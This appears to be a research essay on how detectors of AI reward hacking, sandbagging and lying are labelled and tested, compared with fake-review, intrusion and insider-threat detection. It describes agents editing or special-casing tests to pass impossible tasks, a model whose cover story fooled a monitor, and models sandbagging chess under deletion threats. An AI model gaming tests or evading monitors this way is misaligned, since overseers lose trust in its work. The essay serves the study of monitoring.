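A useless test has a diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) of 1. METR's best reward-hacking monitor, with a true positive rate of 0.87 and a false positive rate of 0.05, has a DOR of about 127. In *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (1999), Lijmer, Mol and colleagues compared studies across many tests. Studies that recruited cases and controls as separate groups reported DORs 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If METR's figure were inflated by a factor of three, the true DOR would be about 42, and the monitor would catch 69% of reward hacks instead of 87% at the same false positive rate.

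A factor of three matters a lot in that calculation, but there is no reason to expect the same factor in AI monitoring, and it varies in medicine too. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms (a ratio that large must refer to odds, not percentages). *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* (Boschetti, Nilius and colleagues, 2024) found mixed results in 308 studies of tests for blood clots. Among laboratory tests, studies with possible flaws in patient selection reported specificity (the share of healthy people the test clears) 16.3 percentage points higher, but sensitivity 7.6 points lower. After adjustment across all the tests, the DOR in such studies was 0.74 times that in the others, with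 an interval from 0.36 to 1.51, so the flaws could have raised or lowered it. This category covers many flaws besides separate control groups, which may be why the effect is weaker than in the 1999 analysis.

MALT has the design that worries medical researchers. Its cases are reward hacks that reviewers confirmed, and its controls are runs that reviewers confirmed as innocent. METR's main results leave out runs with other labels, such as those where an agent tried to guess a key by brute force. METR mainly wanted to know whether monitors could separate misbehaviour from entirely benign work, and it treats classifying the other runs correctly as a harder problem. A monitor in ordinary use also has to classify these runs, and they probably cause many of its false alarms.

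### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Researchers can avoid searching for cheats by setting tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such tasks from two existing collections: LiveCodeBench, which has short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which has bugs from real software projects. They had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a test that expected f(2) to equal 4 might expect 5 instead. In the "conflicting" version, the tests required both answers. Agents could read and edit the tests, but were told not to modify them and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

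Zhong and colleagues rigged the tests so that an agent could pass only by departing from its instructions, which means a passing run can be labelled without reading its transcript. The cases are still natural in that nobody asked the agents to misbehave. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test or counted how often a function had run so it could give a different answer the second time. GPT-5 even created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text.

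The label depends on the altered test being sound. On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each new test against the known correct solution and against no solution, and discarded the test if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They had no standard solutions for LiveCodeBench, so they skipped the check there. GPT-5 passed only three of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench tasks (2.9%), so even a couple of faulty tests would distort that rate. The label also depends on the agent seeing the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid them, almost no agents passed, and most that did seemed to have written unusually tolerant code without trying to cheat.

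Zhong and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as monitors, which caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Sonnet caught 42–50% and Opus 57–65%. The larger codebases probably explain much of the drop. But the collection also includes kinds of cheats that a search would tend to miss, because no person or model had to recognise a cheat for it to be included. In one case, the task was to stop using some outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the outdated name priority and justified this as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

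In the comparison runs, agents had passed the original, solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues read some of the comparison runs that the monitors had flagged and found that the agents had cheated in most of them. The share of comparison runs that a monitor flags is therefore only an upper limit on its false positive rate.

### Checking automatic labels by hand

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, see two weaknesses in labelling by impossible tasks. The method misses agents that try to cheat and fail, and many of the cheats it records are corrections to a wrong test, which break the instructions but are arguably what a user would want. They therefore used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, nearly all solvable, and gave each agent a folder containing the tests and the script that runs them. Nine were ambiguous because a test was wrong or the tests rejected some valid answers.

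They labelled the results in three ways and had a person review whatever any of the methods flagged.

The first method was to hold back up to ten tests per problem. A program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one may have memorised the answers. Fourteen programs from three commercial coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI) did so. Reviewers judged that seven were reward hacks, three were heuristic solutions that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Gabor and colleagues' tables imply that the reviewers confirmed 14 reward hacks in total, so the hidden tests caught half of them. Of the other seven, four passed every test and three failed even the visible ones.

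The second method flagged any change to the test files. It mostly caught Gemini deleting the test script after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. In one case, though, Gemini removed the script's time limit, and the reviewers counted that as a reward hack even though the submitted program was correct.

The third method used a language model as a judge, which read the problem and the final program. Gabor and colleagues compared seven judges with the human labels on 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. On unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. On the ambiguous problems, every judge missed at least two hacks, though Gabor and colleagues consider nearly all of GPT-5's errors there debatable.

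Gabor and colleagues conclude that language-model judges are highly effective in clear cases, but their evidence is limited. They report 12 reward hacks, although their other figures add up to 11, and only four of those were on unambiguous problems. A judge that catches half of all hacks would catch all four one time in 16. The reviewers also checked only some of the unflagged submissions, and Gabor and colleagues assumed that the rest were not hacks. If every method missed a hack, the judge would be counted as correct for not flagging it.

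The count also depends heavily on the definition of reward hacking, which differs between TRACE and METR. GPT-5 classified 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking in the strict sense, but 25.3% when heuristic solutions were included.

### Why deception is harder to label

A reviewer can usually tell whether a program edits its own tests by reading the code. Deception is harder to label because it requires a judgement about what the model believed and intended. Smith and colleagues want detectors for strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. They use examples to distinguish this from simpler kinds of deception. A stick insect misleads predators by its appearance. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A poker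 player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will believe.

One way to tell whether the dog is more like the poker player is to see what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it has probably just learned a habit. The correct label therefore depends on what the dog would do in other circumstances, which a record of one afternoon can't show. A transcript of one conversation has the same limitation.

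This kind of inference is easier with animals, because observers know roughly what an animal wants. If a hungry dog walks past a closed cupboard of food, it probably doesn't know the food is there. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and changing the situation to test a belief can also change the belief. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the instruction may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake.

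Role-play causes the opposite problem. One scenario in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied there had been a breach, but surrounded the denial with descriptions of its rigid posture and unwavering gaze. MASK would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues think Gemini treated the prompt as a fiction-writing exercise. In such scenarios, a simple request to stop role-playing nearly always brought it out of character.

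They consider five ways around these difficulties and think that all of them help without being sufficient.

One option is to ignore intent and label any statement the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but the reviewer still has to know what the model believes and decide whether a false statement made in character counts.

Another way to label cases is to rely on the model's written reasoning. If the model writes down a plan to deceive, the label is usually clear. But if it deceives without writing down a plan, the run is mislabelled as honest. Every case labelled as deception then contains an explicit statement of intent, and a detector can get a perfect score by recognising those statements. Such a detector may be useless on later models that can plan a deception without putting it into words.

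Researchers can also try to give a model a known belief by training it on documents that describe an invented fact, then get it to lie about that fact. The training doesn't always work, especially if the fact is implausible, so they have to test whether the model believes it. They then face the original problem again, and training the model to hide the belief makes the test even harder.

A developer might instead train a detector on simple lies and hope that it also works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody can check whether it has worked without confidently labelled cases of strategic deception.

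The remaining option is to study misbehaviour in more natural settings, where agents run commands as well as talk. These settings help because the best evidence of deceit is often an action that contradicts what someone says, and a model in a plain conversation can only talk. But natural cases are no easier to label, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all. Smith and colleagues suggest that it may be more practical for now to build detectors for specific acts, such as changing a test to pass it.

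Reviewers can often label reward hacks without guessing what the model believed. METR's monitors found reward hacks about as well when METR hid the agent's reasoning, although few of the hacks came with visible reasoning in the first place. Hiding the reasoning made the monitors noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging, since a deliberate error can look exactly like an honest one. To label a reward hack, a reviewer has to know what the code does and what the task allowed. People can disagree about what the task allowed, as they do over agents that correct a faulty test, but they can base their arguments on the instructions.

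## Testing transfer in fake reviews, network intrusion and insider threat

Measuring the staged-to-natural gap requires two labelled collections of the same misbehaviour, one staged and one natural. A researcher can train a detector on either collection and test it on unused records from either, which gives four results.

| | Tested on staged cases | Tested on natural cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on staged cases | SS | SN |
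| Trained on natural cases | NS | NN |

Developers who have only staged cases can report only SS. Once they use the detector on real records, they get SN. The drop from one to the other has two parts:

SS − SN = (SS − NN) + (NN − SN)

SS − NN compares detectors tested on the same kind of case they were trained on, so a positive difference means that natural cases are harder to detect even after training on natural cases. NN − SN changes only the training and keeps the test the same, so the difference is the loss in transfer.

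Suppose the accuracies are 92% for SS, 78% for NN and 63% for SN (these figures are invented). Accuracy drops 29 points from SS to SN, 14 because natural cases are harder and 15 because of the transfer from staged to natural cases. More lifelike staged cases might recover the 15 points. To recover the other 14, the developer would probably need a different kind of evidence, such as payment histories as well as text.

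The split is only fair if both detectors are of the same type and train on similar numbers of records. A developer with 10,000 staged cases and 50 natural ones will get a low NN for lack of natural examples. That makes natural cases look harder than they are and the transfer loss look smaller, or even negative. NS doesn't enter the sum, but it helps to explain a transfer loss. If a detector trained on natural cases does well on staged ones, but one trained on staged cases does badly on natural ones, the staged cases probably contain the natural cues plus some easier ones that natural cases lack.

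### Hotel reviews at a dollar each

Researchers have filled in three of the four cells for fake reviews, all with the simple word-counting classifiers of the early 2010s. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, one dollar per fake review. Each worker had to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a favourable review that seemed to come from a guest. This produced 400 fakes, 20 for each of 20 popular Chicago hotels. For comparison, they took 400 five-star reviews of the same hotels from TripAdvisor. They left out first-time reviewers, whose reviews were more likely to be fake, and matched the two sets for review length.

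Ott and colleagues' classifier gave a weight to each word and each pair of adjacent words, then added up the weights. It classified 89.6% of the reviews correctly, all of them about hotels it had not seen in training. Three students who read 160 of the reviews classified 53% to 62% of them correctly. Ott and colleagues took the students' difficulty as a sign that the fakes were convincing, but the classifier's result shows that fakes that convince people can still be easy for a classifier to detect.

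In a version of the classifier that also counted psychological categories of words, "my husband", "vacation" and "luxury" indicated a fake review, while "bathroom", "floor" and "small" indicated a genuine one. Someone who has never been to a hotel can't easily describe its bathroom, so the classifier may have learned to recognise reviewers who hadn't stayed there. That would not help detect fake reviews by guests the hotel had bribed.

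### The same method on Yelp

The review site Yelp uses a secret algorithm to move suspicious reviews to a separate public list. *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2013) treated the filtered reviews as fake and the rest as genuine, and tried Ott's method on them. The method was 67.8% accurate.

The 67.8% belongs in the natural-to-natural cell because the classifier was also trained on Yelp reviews. Its gap from 89.6% therefore doesn't show the effect of moving a detector from staged reviews to real ones. The reviews also differed in other ways, since the Yelp set covered restaurants and included every star rating, whereas Ott's reviews were all favourable and all about hotels.

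Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated Ott's experiment on the original data, then ran it on Yelp's four- and five-star reviews of popular Chicago hotels, 416 of which Yelp had filtered. Finally, they trained the classifier on Ott's reviews and tested it on Yelp reviews of the same 20 hotels. Every experiment used equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews, so guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, single words | Accuracy, words and pairs |
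|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced | Crowdsourced (SS) | 87.8% | 88.8% |
| Yelp | Yelp (NN) | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Crowdsourced | Yelp (SN) | 52.8% | 53.1% |

The classifier trained on crowdsourced fake reviews was barely better than chance on Yelp and caught less than a third of the filtered reviews. When it used single words, performance fell by 35.0 points in total, with 20.2 due to harder cases and 14.8 due to transfer. When it used single words and word pairs, performance fell by 35.7 points, with 23.9 due to harder cases and 11.8 due to transfer.

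The classifier trained on Yelp's own reviews was only 17.6 points better than guessing, and training on crowdsourced reviews instead removed 14.8 of those points. Almost nothing it learned from the staged fakes helped it detect the natural ones. Transfer looks like the smaller problem because the classifier had so few points to lose.

Most of this problem came from the fake reviews, not the genuine ones. When Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the genuine TripAdvisor reviews in the training set with unfiltered Yelp reviews, accuracy rose by less than two points.

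### How the words differ

To find out why the Yelp reviews were harder, Mukherjee and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in fake and genuine reviews. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(F‖N) = Σ F(w) · log₂[F(w) / N(w)]

Here F(w) is word w's share of all the words in fake reviews, N(w) is its share in genuine reviews, and the sum runs over every word. The divergence is 0 if every word has the same share in both. Its value depends on the order of F and N, because KL(F‖N) gives most weight to words that are common in fakes, and KL(N‖F) to words that are common in genuine reviews. A symmetrical version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 to 1.

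The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.274 for Ott's data and 0.125 for the comparable Yelp hotels, so word use in Yelp's filtered reviews was much closer to that of genuine reviews than word use in Ott's fakes was. In Ott's data, the KL divergence was nearly equal in the two directions, at 1.01 and 1.10, because many words were more common in the fakes than in genuine reviews and many others were rarer. For the Yelp hotels, KL(F‖N) was 2.06 and KL(N‖F) was 0.93. About 200 words accounted for 70% of the difference between these two values, and filtered reviews overused most of them. Examples from the full set of hotel reviews include "us", "price", "feel" and "deal".

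Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the crowd workers had faked reviews poorly, perhaps because they knew little about the hotels and had no stake in the result. The researchers thought the real fakers had copied ordinary language but overused a few words.

Some of the word frequencies behind this explanation are hard to believe. The reported frequency of "we" in the crowdsourced fakes is about 0.012% of words, or roughly five uses in all 400 reviews, yet the one fake that Ott and colleagues print as an example contains five. This casts doubt on the explanation but not on the drop in accuracy, because the accuracies don't depend on these frequencies.

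### Is a filtered review a fake review?

The Yelp results assume that the filtered reviews were fake. *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors* objects that Yelp also hides short or poor reviews, which may be genuine. Kamerer, in *Understanding the Yelp review filter*, found that nothing about a review itself was related to whether Yelp filtered it. Traits of the reviewer were strong predictors, and Yelp was much more likely to filter reviews by people who rarely posted and had few connections on the site. If that is right, a classifier that uses only the text could do badly on Yelp even if the actual fakes were easy to recognise.

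Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the filter is reasonable, without claiming it is perfect. About three quarters of the people with filtered reviews had posted six or more reviews in one day, while 90% of other reviewers had never posted more than three in a day. Adding five such behaviours to the words in the classifier raised its accuracy on restaurants to 86.1%. They also suspect that Yelp's filter uses behaviour. If it does, their classifier had partly reconstructed the filter, and its accuracy is no evidence that the filter is right. Their frequent posters also don't fit well with Kamerer's occasional reviewers, although an account that posts six reviews in a day and then disappears would match both descriptions.

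A rough calculation shows how many wrong labels it would take to explain the Yelp result. Suppose that a text classifier trained on Yelp could really recognise fakes there with the same 87.8% accuracy as in Ott's data, and that a share ρ of the test labels were wrong at random. Its measured accuracy would be

0.878 · (1 − ρ) + 0.122 · ρ

This equals 0.676 when ρ is about 0.27. If all the errors were genuine reviews that Yelp had filtered, just over half of the filtered reviews would have to be genuine. That share is large, but the Yelp data don't rule it out, and errors in the training labels would lower the share needed.

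With that many wrong labels, the classifier trained on crowdsourced reviews, which scored 52.8%, would have an accuracy of about 56% on correct labels. The total drop would still be about 32 points, but all of it would be transfer loss, because natural fakes would be no harder to detect than staged ones. The evidence that the classifier fails to transfer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that natural fakes are harder to detect.

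### Lying, ownership and the website

The staged-to-staged figure also has problems, because Ott's fake and genuine reviews came from different websites and the people who wrote the fakes had not used the product. Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2021), in *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection*, measured how much each of these differences helps a classifier.

Soldner and colleagues recruited 1,169 people on Prolific, a site for research participants, to write about smartphones. Owners wrote either an honest review of their phone or one that gave the opposite of their real opinion. Other participants wrote fake reviews of phones they had never owned. The researchers then collected Amazon reviews by verified buyers, matched where possible to the same phones and ratings, and treated them as honest.

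| Differences between the fake and honest reviews | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60.3% | 69.9% |
| Honesty and ownership | 66.2% | 74.2% |
| Honesty and website | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| Honesty, ownership and website | 88.1% | 87.8% |

The last row has the same design as Ott's experiment and nearly the same accuracy. Most of that accuracy seems to come from the website each review came from. A classifier separating honest Prolific reviews from honest Amazon reviews did about as well as the one in the third row. Soldner and colleagues put the overestimate from both extra differences at 25% to 46% in relative terms, which is about 18 percentage points for negative reviews and 28 for positive ones.

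A large SS − NN can therefore mean that staged cases are too easy, not that natural cases are especially hard. Soldner and colleagues got 60.3% accuracy on positive reviews that differed only in honesty. Mukherjee and colleagues got 67.6% on favourable Yelp reviews, but the comparison is loose because the products and classifiers were different. Soldner and colleagues also removed every feature that did not vary within a class, leaving fewer than 400 single words and 60 word pairs, which may have made lying harder to detect. They admit that some verified Amazon reviews may be fake, since sellers can get around the verification.

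Staged reviews also differ depending on who writes them. Li, Ott and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, had hotel employees write fake praise of their own hotels and fake complaints about a competitor. A classifier could tell the employees' fakes from the crowd workers' with about 76% accuracy, although both were staged. The employees knew what a hotel looks like inside, so their fakes included the physical detail that the crowdsourced ones lacked.

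A change of subject can lower a classifier's score as much as a change from staged to natural reviews. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on Chicago hotel reviews, it scored 79.9% on New York hotels and 78.5% on restaurants, but only 55.0% on doctors. All the fake reviews were crowdsourced. If a classifier trained on staged hotel reviews does poorly on natural reviews of doctors, either change could be the cause. Mukherjee and colleagues avoided this by testing on the same 20 hotels.

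### Reviews that sellers bought

Researchers can get better labels than a website's filter provides by finding out where sellers buy their reviews. The DeRev collection began with books whose authors were accused of buying favourable Amazon reviews. According to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension*, only 236 of the 6,819 reviews had labels reliable enough to keep, half of them fake and half genuine. (*Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* mistakenly describes all 6,819 as highly credible fakes.) Soldner and colleagues cite a later experiment with DeRev in which crowdsourced fakes differed from those on Amazon, though the two sets did not always review the same books.

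*Online Deception Detection Refueled by Real World Data Collection* gathers 10,114 deceptive Amazon reviews of products targeted on crowdsourcing sites. Of these, 4,555 are for Kindle books and only 38 are for kitchen products. A staged collection with equal numbers for each product would not show this imbalance.

He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, directly observed the market for fake reviews. Sellers advertised in private Facebook groups and usually refunded the price of the product once the customer had posted a five-star review. Research assistants randomly sampled about 1,500 products from these groups. The researchers added 2,714 competing products for comparison, then trained classifiers on 80% of all the products to identify which of the rest had sellers who bought reviews.

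The labels are for products, not individual reviews, so they identify sellers who were buying reviews but not which reviews were bought. Some competitors may also have bought reviews elsewhere, in which case their labels are wrong.

A classifier that used the words in a product's reviews had an AUROC of 0.857. The AUROC was 0.874 for one that used ratings, timing and similar data, and 0.890 for one that used the network of shared reviewers. Using all the evidence together, including images, gave 0.932. The result for words is better than the Yelp results might suggest, but this classifier used all of a product's reviews at once, which is easier than classifying a single review.

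The network is useful because sellers must recruit from the same limited pool of people willing to sell reviews, so products with bought reviews share many reviewers. A seller can ask for more natural wording, but finding new reviewers costs more. Ott's data lacks this evidence because each worker wrote one review and had no history on the site. Staging made the text easier to classify and removed some of the best evidence for detecting real fakes.

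Martens and Maalej (2019), in *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores*, had similar success with natural cases. People who sell app reviews upload screenshots to prove they have done the work, and some of these were publicly accessible. Martens and Maalej collected 60,431 fake reviews, nearly all from one provider, and found 8,607 of them still in Apple's store. The accounts behind them had written about twelve times as many reviews as ordinary accounts. When one in ten reviews was fake, the classifier had a recall of 91% and an AUROC of 0.98. Its performance on fakes from other providers is less certain. Martens and Maalej also count as fake any review that someone requested and rewarded, even if it was honest, so the classifier detects whether a review was rewarded more than whether it was dishonest.

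Martens and Maalej, like He and colleagues, trained and tested only on natural cases, so their results belong in the NN cell and don't measure transfer. The results do show that natural cases aren't necessarily hard to detect with the right evidence.

### Simulated network traffic

The genuine examples in fake-review research came from real websites, but early tests of intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, used simulated innocent records as well as staged attacks. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built the best-known test sets in 1998 and 1999 with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Real traffic would have exposed private messages, so the laboratory wrote software to imitate the email, browsing and file transfers of an Air Force base. It then ran real attack programs against computers on the test network. The 1999 set contained about 200 attacks of 58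 types.

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh criticised the laboratory for publishing no evidence that its background traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that affect false alarms. Real networks carry malformed packets and the output of badly configured programs, which are harmless but look strange. If a simulation leaves them out, a detector that flags anything strange will seem to raise very few false alarms. McHugh also questioned whether the mix of attacks resembled the mix that real networks face.

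Mahoney and Chan tested this concern in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (2003). They compared the simulated traffic with traffic from a university department's server and found that several properties varied much less in the simulation. One artefact involved the time-to-live counter, a number in each packet that every router on the way reduces by one. Most of the background traffic arrived with a value of 127 or 254, while 126 and 253 usually appeared only in attacks, so a detector could catch attacks by this number alone. The attacks probably came from machines one step further away on the test network.

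Mahoney and Chan then mixed the real server traffic into the simulation and ran five anomaly detectors on the result. The detectors caught fewer attacks, but the reasons for the alarms made more sense. The staged attacks were the same, so the drop came from making the innocent records more realistic. In the fake-review experiments, by contrast, training on more realistic innocent records had made little difference.

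### Red-team cases in a company's own records

In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), Senator and colleagues tested detectors on real records of innocent activity with staged misbehaviour added. The records came from software that monitored about 5,500 computer users at a company and logged around 5.5 million actions a day. An independent red team playing malicious insiders added the misbehaviour, and the detectors searched for it mostly by looking for unusual activity.

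The highest AUROC over two months of data was 0.979. Senator and colleagues also report a lift of up to 65 among the 50 most suspicious user-days, where a user-day is one person's activity on one day. Lift is precision divided by prevalence, so a lift of 65 means malicious user-days were 65 times as common in that group as in the data as a whole. If one user-day in 1,000 were malicious (an invented figure), precision would be 6.5%, and about three of the 50 would be malicious.

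This design rules out the flaw that Mahoney and Chan found in the background traffic. The innocent records include whatever strange but harmless things employees do, so the false alarms are realistic. The staged cases are inserted among records from the same company, which removes the difference in origin that inflated accuracy in Ott's experiment, provided that the insertion leaves no trace in the data. Because the red team worked independently, the developers could not build detectors for cases they had written themselves.

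The design can't control for the red team's ideas about how insiders behave. If real thieves copy files more slowly than the red team did, a detector could do very well in this test and still miss them. The test also counts everyone outside the inserted cases as innocent. If an employee really was stealing data during those two months, a correct alert about the theft would have been counted as a false alarm.

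## How detectors for language-model misbehaviour transfer to new cases

In most transfer tests on language models, a detector is trained on one kind of staged misbehaviour and tested on another. These tests show whether the detector still works when the setting changes, but they don't measure how its performance differs between staged and natural cases. If a detector fails on a new kind of staged lie, there is little reason to trust it on natural ones.

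### Lies told under pressure

Lie detectors for language models have often done badly on lies unlike those in their training data. One possible cause is that the training lies were off-policy (written by a person or another model), so the detector might learn how that writer lies rather than how the monitored model does. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* using on-policy lies, which the monitored model produces itself. They got open-weight models to lie, then fine-tuned some of the same models to say whether they had lied.

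The researchers used 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. In one setting, a model playing a family's spokesman denies a criminal conviction that it confirms when asked neutrally. In another, the prompt warns a chess-playing model that a rating above 1,200 will lead to its deletion, and the model picks the worse of two moves. In a third, worked examples teach the model that a star marks the correct option. It then picks a starred wrong answer and defends the choice without mentioning the star. Other settings used role-play or a user's mistaken opinion.

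Hopkins and colleagues labelled a model's answer under pressure as a candidate lie if it contradicted the model's reply to a neutral question. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers and changed about 25% of the labels. Many of the changed labels concerned sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user against its own stated belief. A hint of the user's opinion sometimes shifted the answer at random, towards or away from that opinion, and the original rule had counted every shift towards it as a lie. The new labels are also uncertain, because Hopkins and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a human annotator on only 65 examples, and the two agreed on 53.

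They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types and tested them on the other half, with equal numbers of lies and truthful answers. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others. Neither longer training nor combining more types of lie closed the gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

The fine-tuned detectors barely outperformed the same models given only a prompt on new types of case. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with only a prompt. GPT-5 set the labels, so some of that score may reflect agreement between language models about what counts as a lie.

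A detector trained on models that denied an ability involving ASCII text did well on the chess setting, where models also sandbag, or pretend to be less able than they are. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms. But training on other types of lie hardly helped to detect sandbagging, and training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie.

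Even within a setting, the honest and lying cases could differ greatly on the surface. In the published chess example, the honest model's prompt describes a strong player, while the lying model is threatened with deletion. A detector could separate the two by recognising the threat, much as classifiers separated fake from genuine reviews by the website each came from.

These results show that off-policy training data can't be the only cause of poor transfer, because the detectors transferred poorly without it. It may still contribute. Testing that would require training matching detectors on off-policy lies from the same settings and comparing the two sets of detectors on new types of lies.

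The models wrote the on-policy lies themselves, but the researchers designed the prompts to provoke them, and in some debate scenarios they told the model outright to lie. Both the 0.95 and the 0.70 to 0.75 are therefore scores on staged cases. Hopkins and colleagues did not test reward hacking or strategic deception in actual use.

### Why the detectors may have failed

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations, and more than one could be true.

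A model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the setting with the stars, one process may pick the starred option while another writes a justification from the content of the question. If the two don't exchange information, the model isn't hiding anything when it leaves out the star, and training it to report a lie means training it to report a fact it can't access. In support of this explanation, Hopkins and colleagues point out that models were better at detecting whether an AI in a transcript had lied than whether they themselves had. They also suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character, which could explain the same difference. They did not examine the models' internals to decide between the two explanations.

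Some of the lies may instead be reflexes, like the stick insect's disguise in Smith and colleagues' example. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it because of how the question is worded, without trying to mislead anyone. One sycophancy setting tested whether a model judges a statement differently when the statement appears to be its own. GPT-5 reviewed the labels in that setting and changed 46% of them. A detector trained on such labels may learn only to recognise agreement.

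Pressure may also change what the model believes. A model playing a company's spokesman may hold the spokesman's view of a product recall, so its answer contradicts its earlier one without being a lie. The detector would then learn to recognise a change of context rather than a lie. This could explain why training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

The explanations call for different remedies. If many of the answers labelled as lies are reflexes or changes of belief, wrong labels cause some of the poor performance, and better labels would give a more accurate score. If a model can't inspect the cause of its answer, better labels won't help it report on itself, but a separate monitor reading the transcript might still succeed.

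### Whether trained liars believe otherwise

Kretschmar and colleagues had already reported poor transfer in 2025 with Liars' Bench, a collection that includes both prompted lies and lies by models trained to tell them. Activation probes and a classifier based on follow-up questions both scored near chance in many of its settings. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute question how much such results prove.

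They define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might only be giving the kind of conditioned response that Smith and colleagues described. In either case, a detector that reports no lie is right, but the test counts this as a miss.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight models that earlier researchers had trained to hide something. For most families, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For three families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One team wrote that its sandbagging models probably didn't think of themselves as sandbagging.

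The strongest evidence came from models trained to assume the user is a man, or to assume the user is a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues tested these models on tasks that depend on the user's gender without asking about it, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective changes with the speaker's gender. The Liars' Bench model trained to assume a male user did so 49% of the time. An older model trained to assume a female user assumed a male user 23% of the time. Even a model with a firm belief about the user's gender wouldn't reveal it in every answer, because some tasks can be completed without it.

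Some of the prompted lies in Liars' Bench may be correct answers, because the answer key used to label them may contain errors. In one setting, models answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous science, and a wrong answer in a harmful context counts as a lie if the model had answered correctly in harmless ones. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key for 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

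Labelling errors on that scale would lower a good detector's score without bringing it near chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of innocent records that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, so chance is 0.5. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and flags 5% of honest answers, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.925. If 34% of the labelled lies are honest answers, its measured recall is

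0.66 × 0.90 + 0.34 × 0.05 = 0.61

and its measured balanced accuracy is (0.61 + 0.95)/2 = 0.78. To bring that down to 0.55, about 88% of the labelled lies would have to be honest answers. Scattered errors are unlikely to reach that level. But if a trained model never held the opposite belief, every lie attributed to it is mislabelled. Missing beliefs could therefore explain a score near chance where ordinary labelling errors could not.

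### Testing lies with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to test whether detectors fail on models that do hold the opposite belief. They started from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and used seven hidden behaviours, such as making deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English and inventing citations in answers about AI safety. They gave the model a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it. They then lightly edited the model's responses and fine-tuned the model on them without the prompt.

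They kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Because they had trained the models on that reasoning, it might not reflect what the models believed, so they also tested some of them on new tasks. The gender models acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

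Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors:

- The Apollo probe learns from a model's activations as it states simple facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the point where the model answers "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question about whether it lied.
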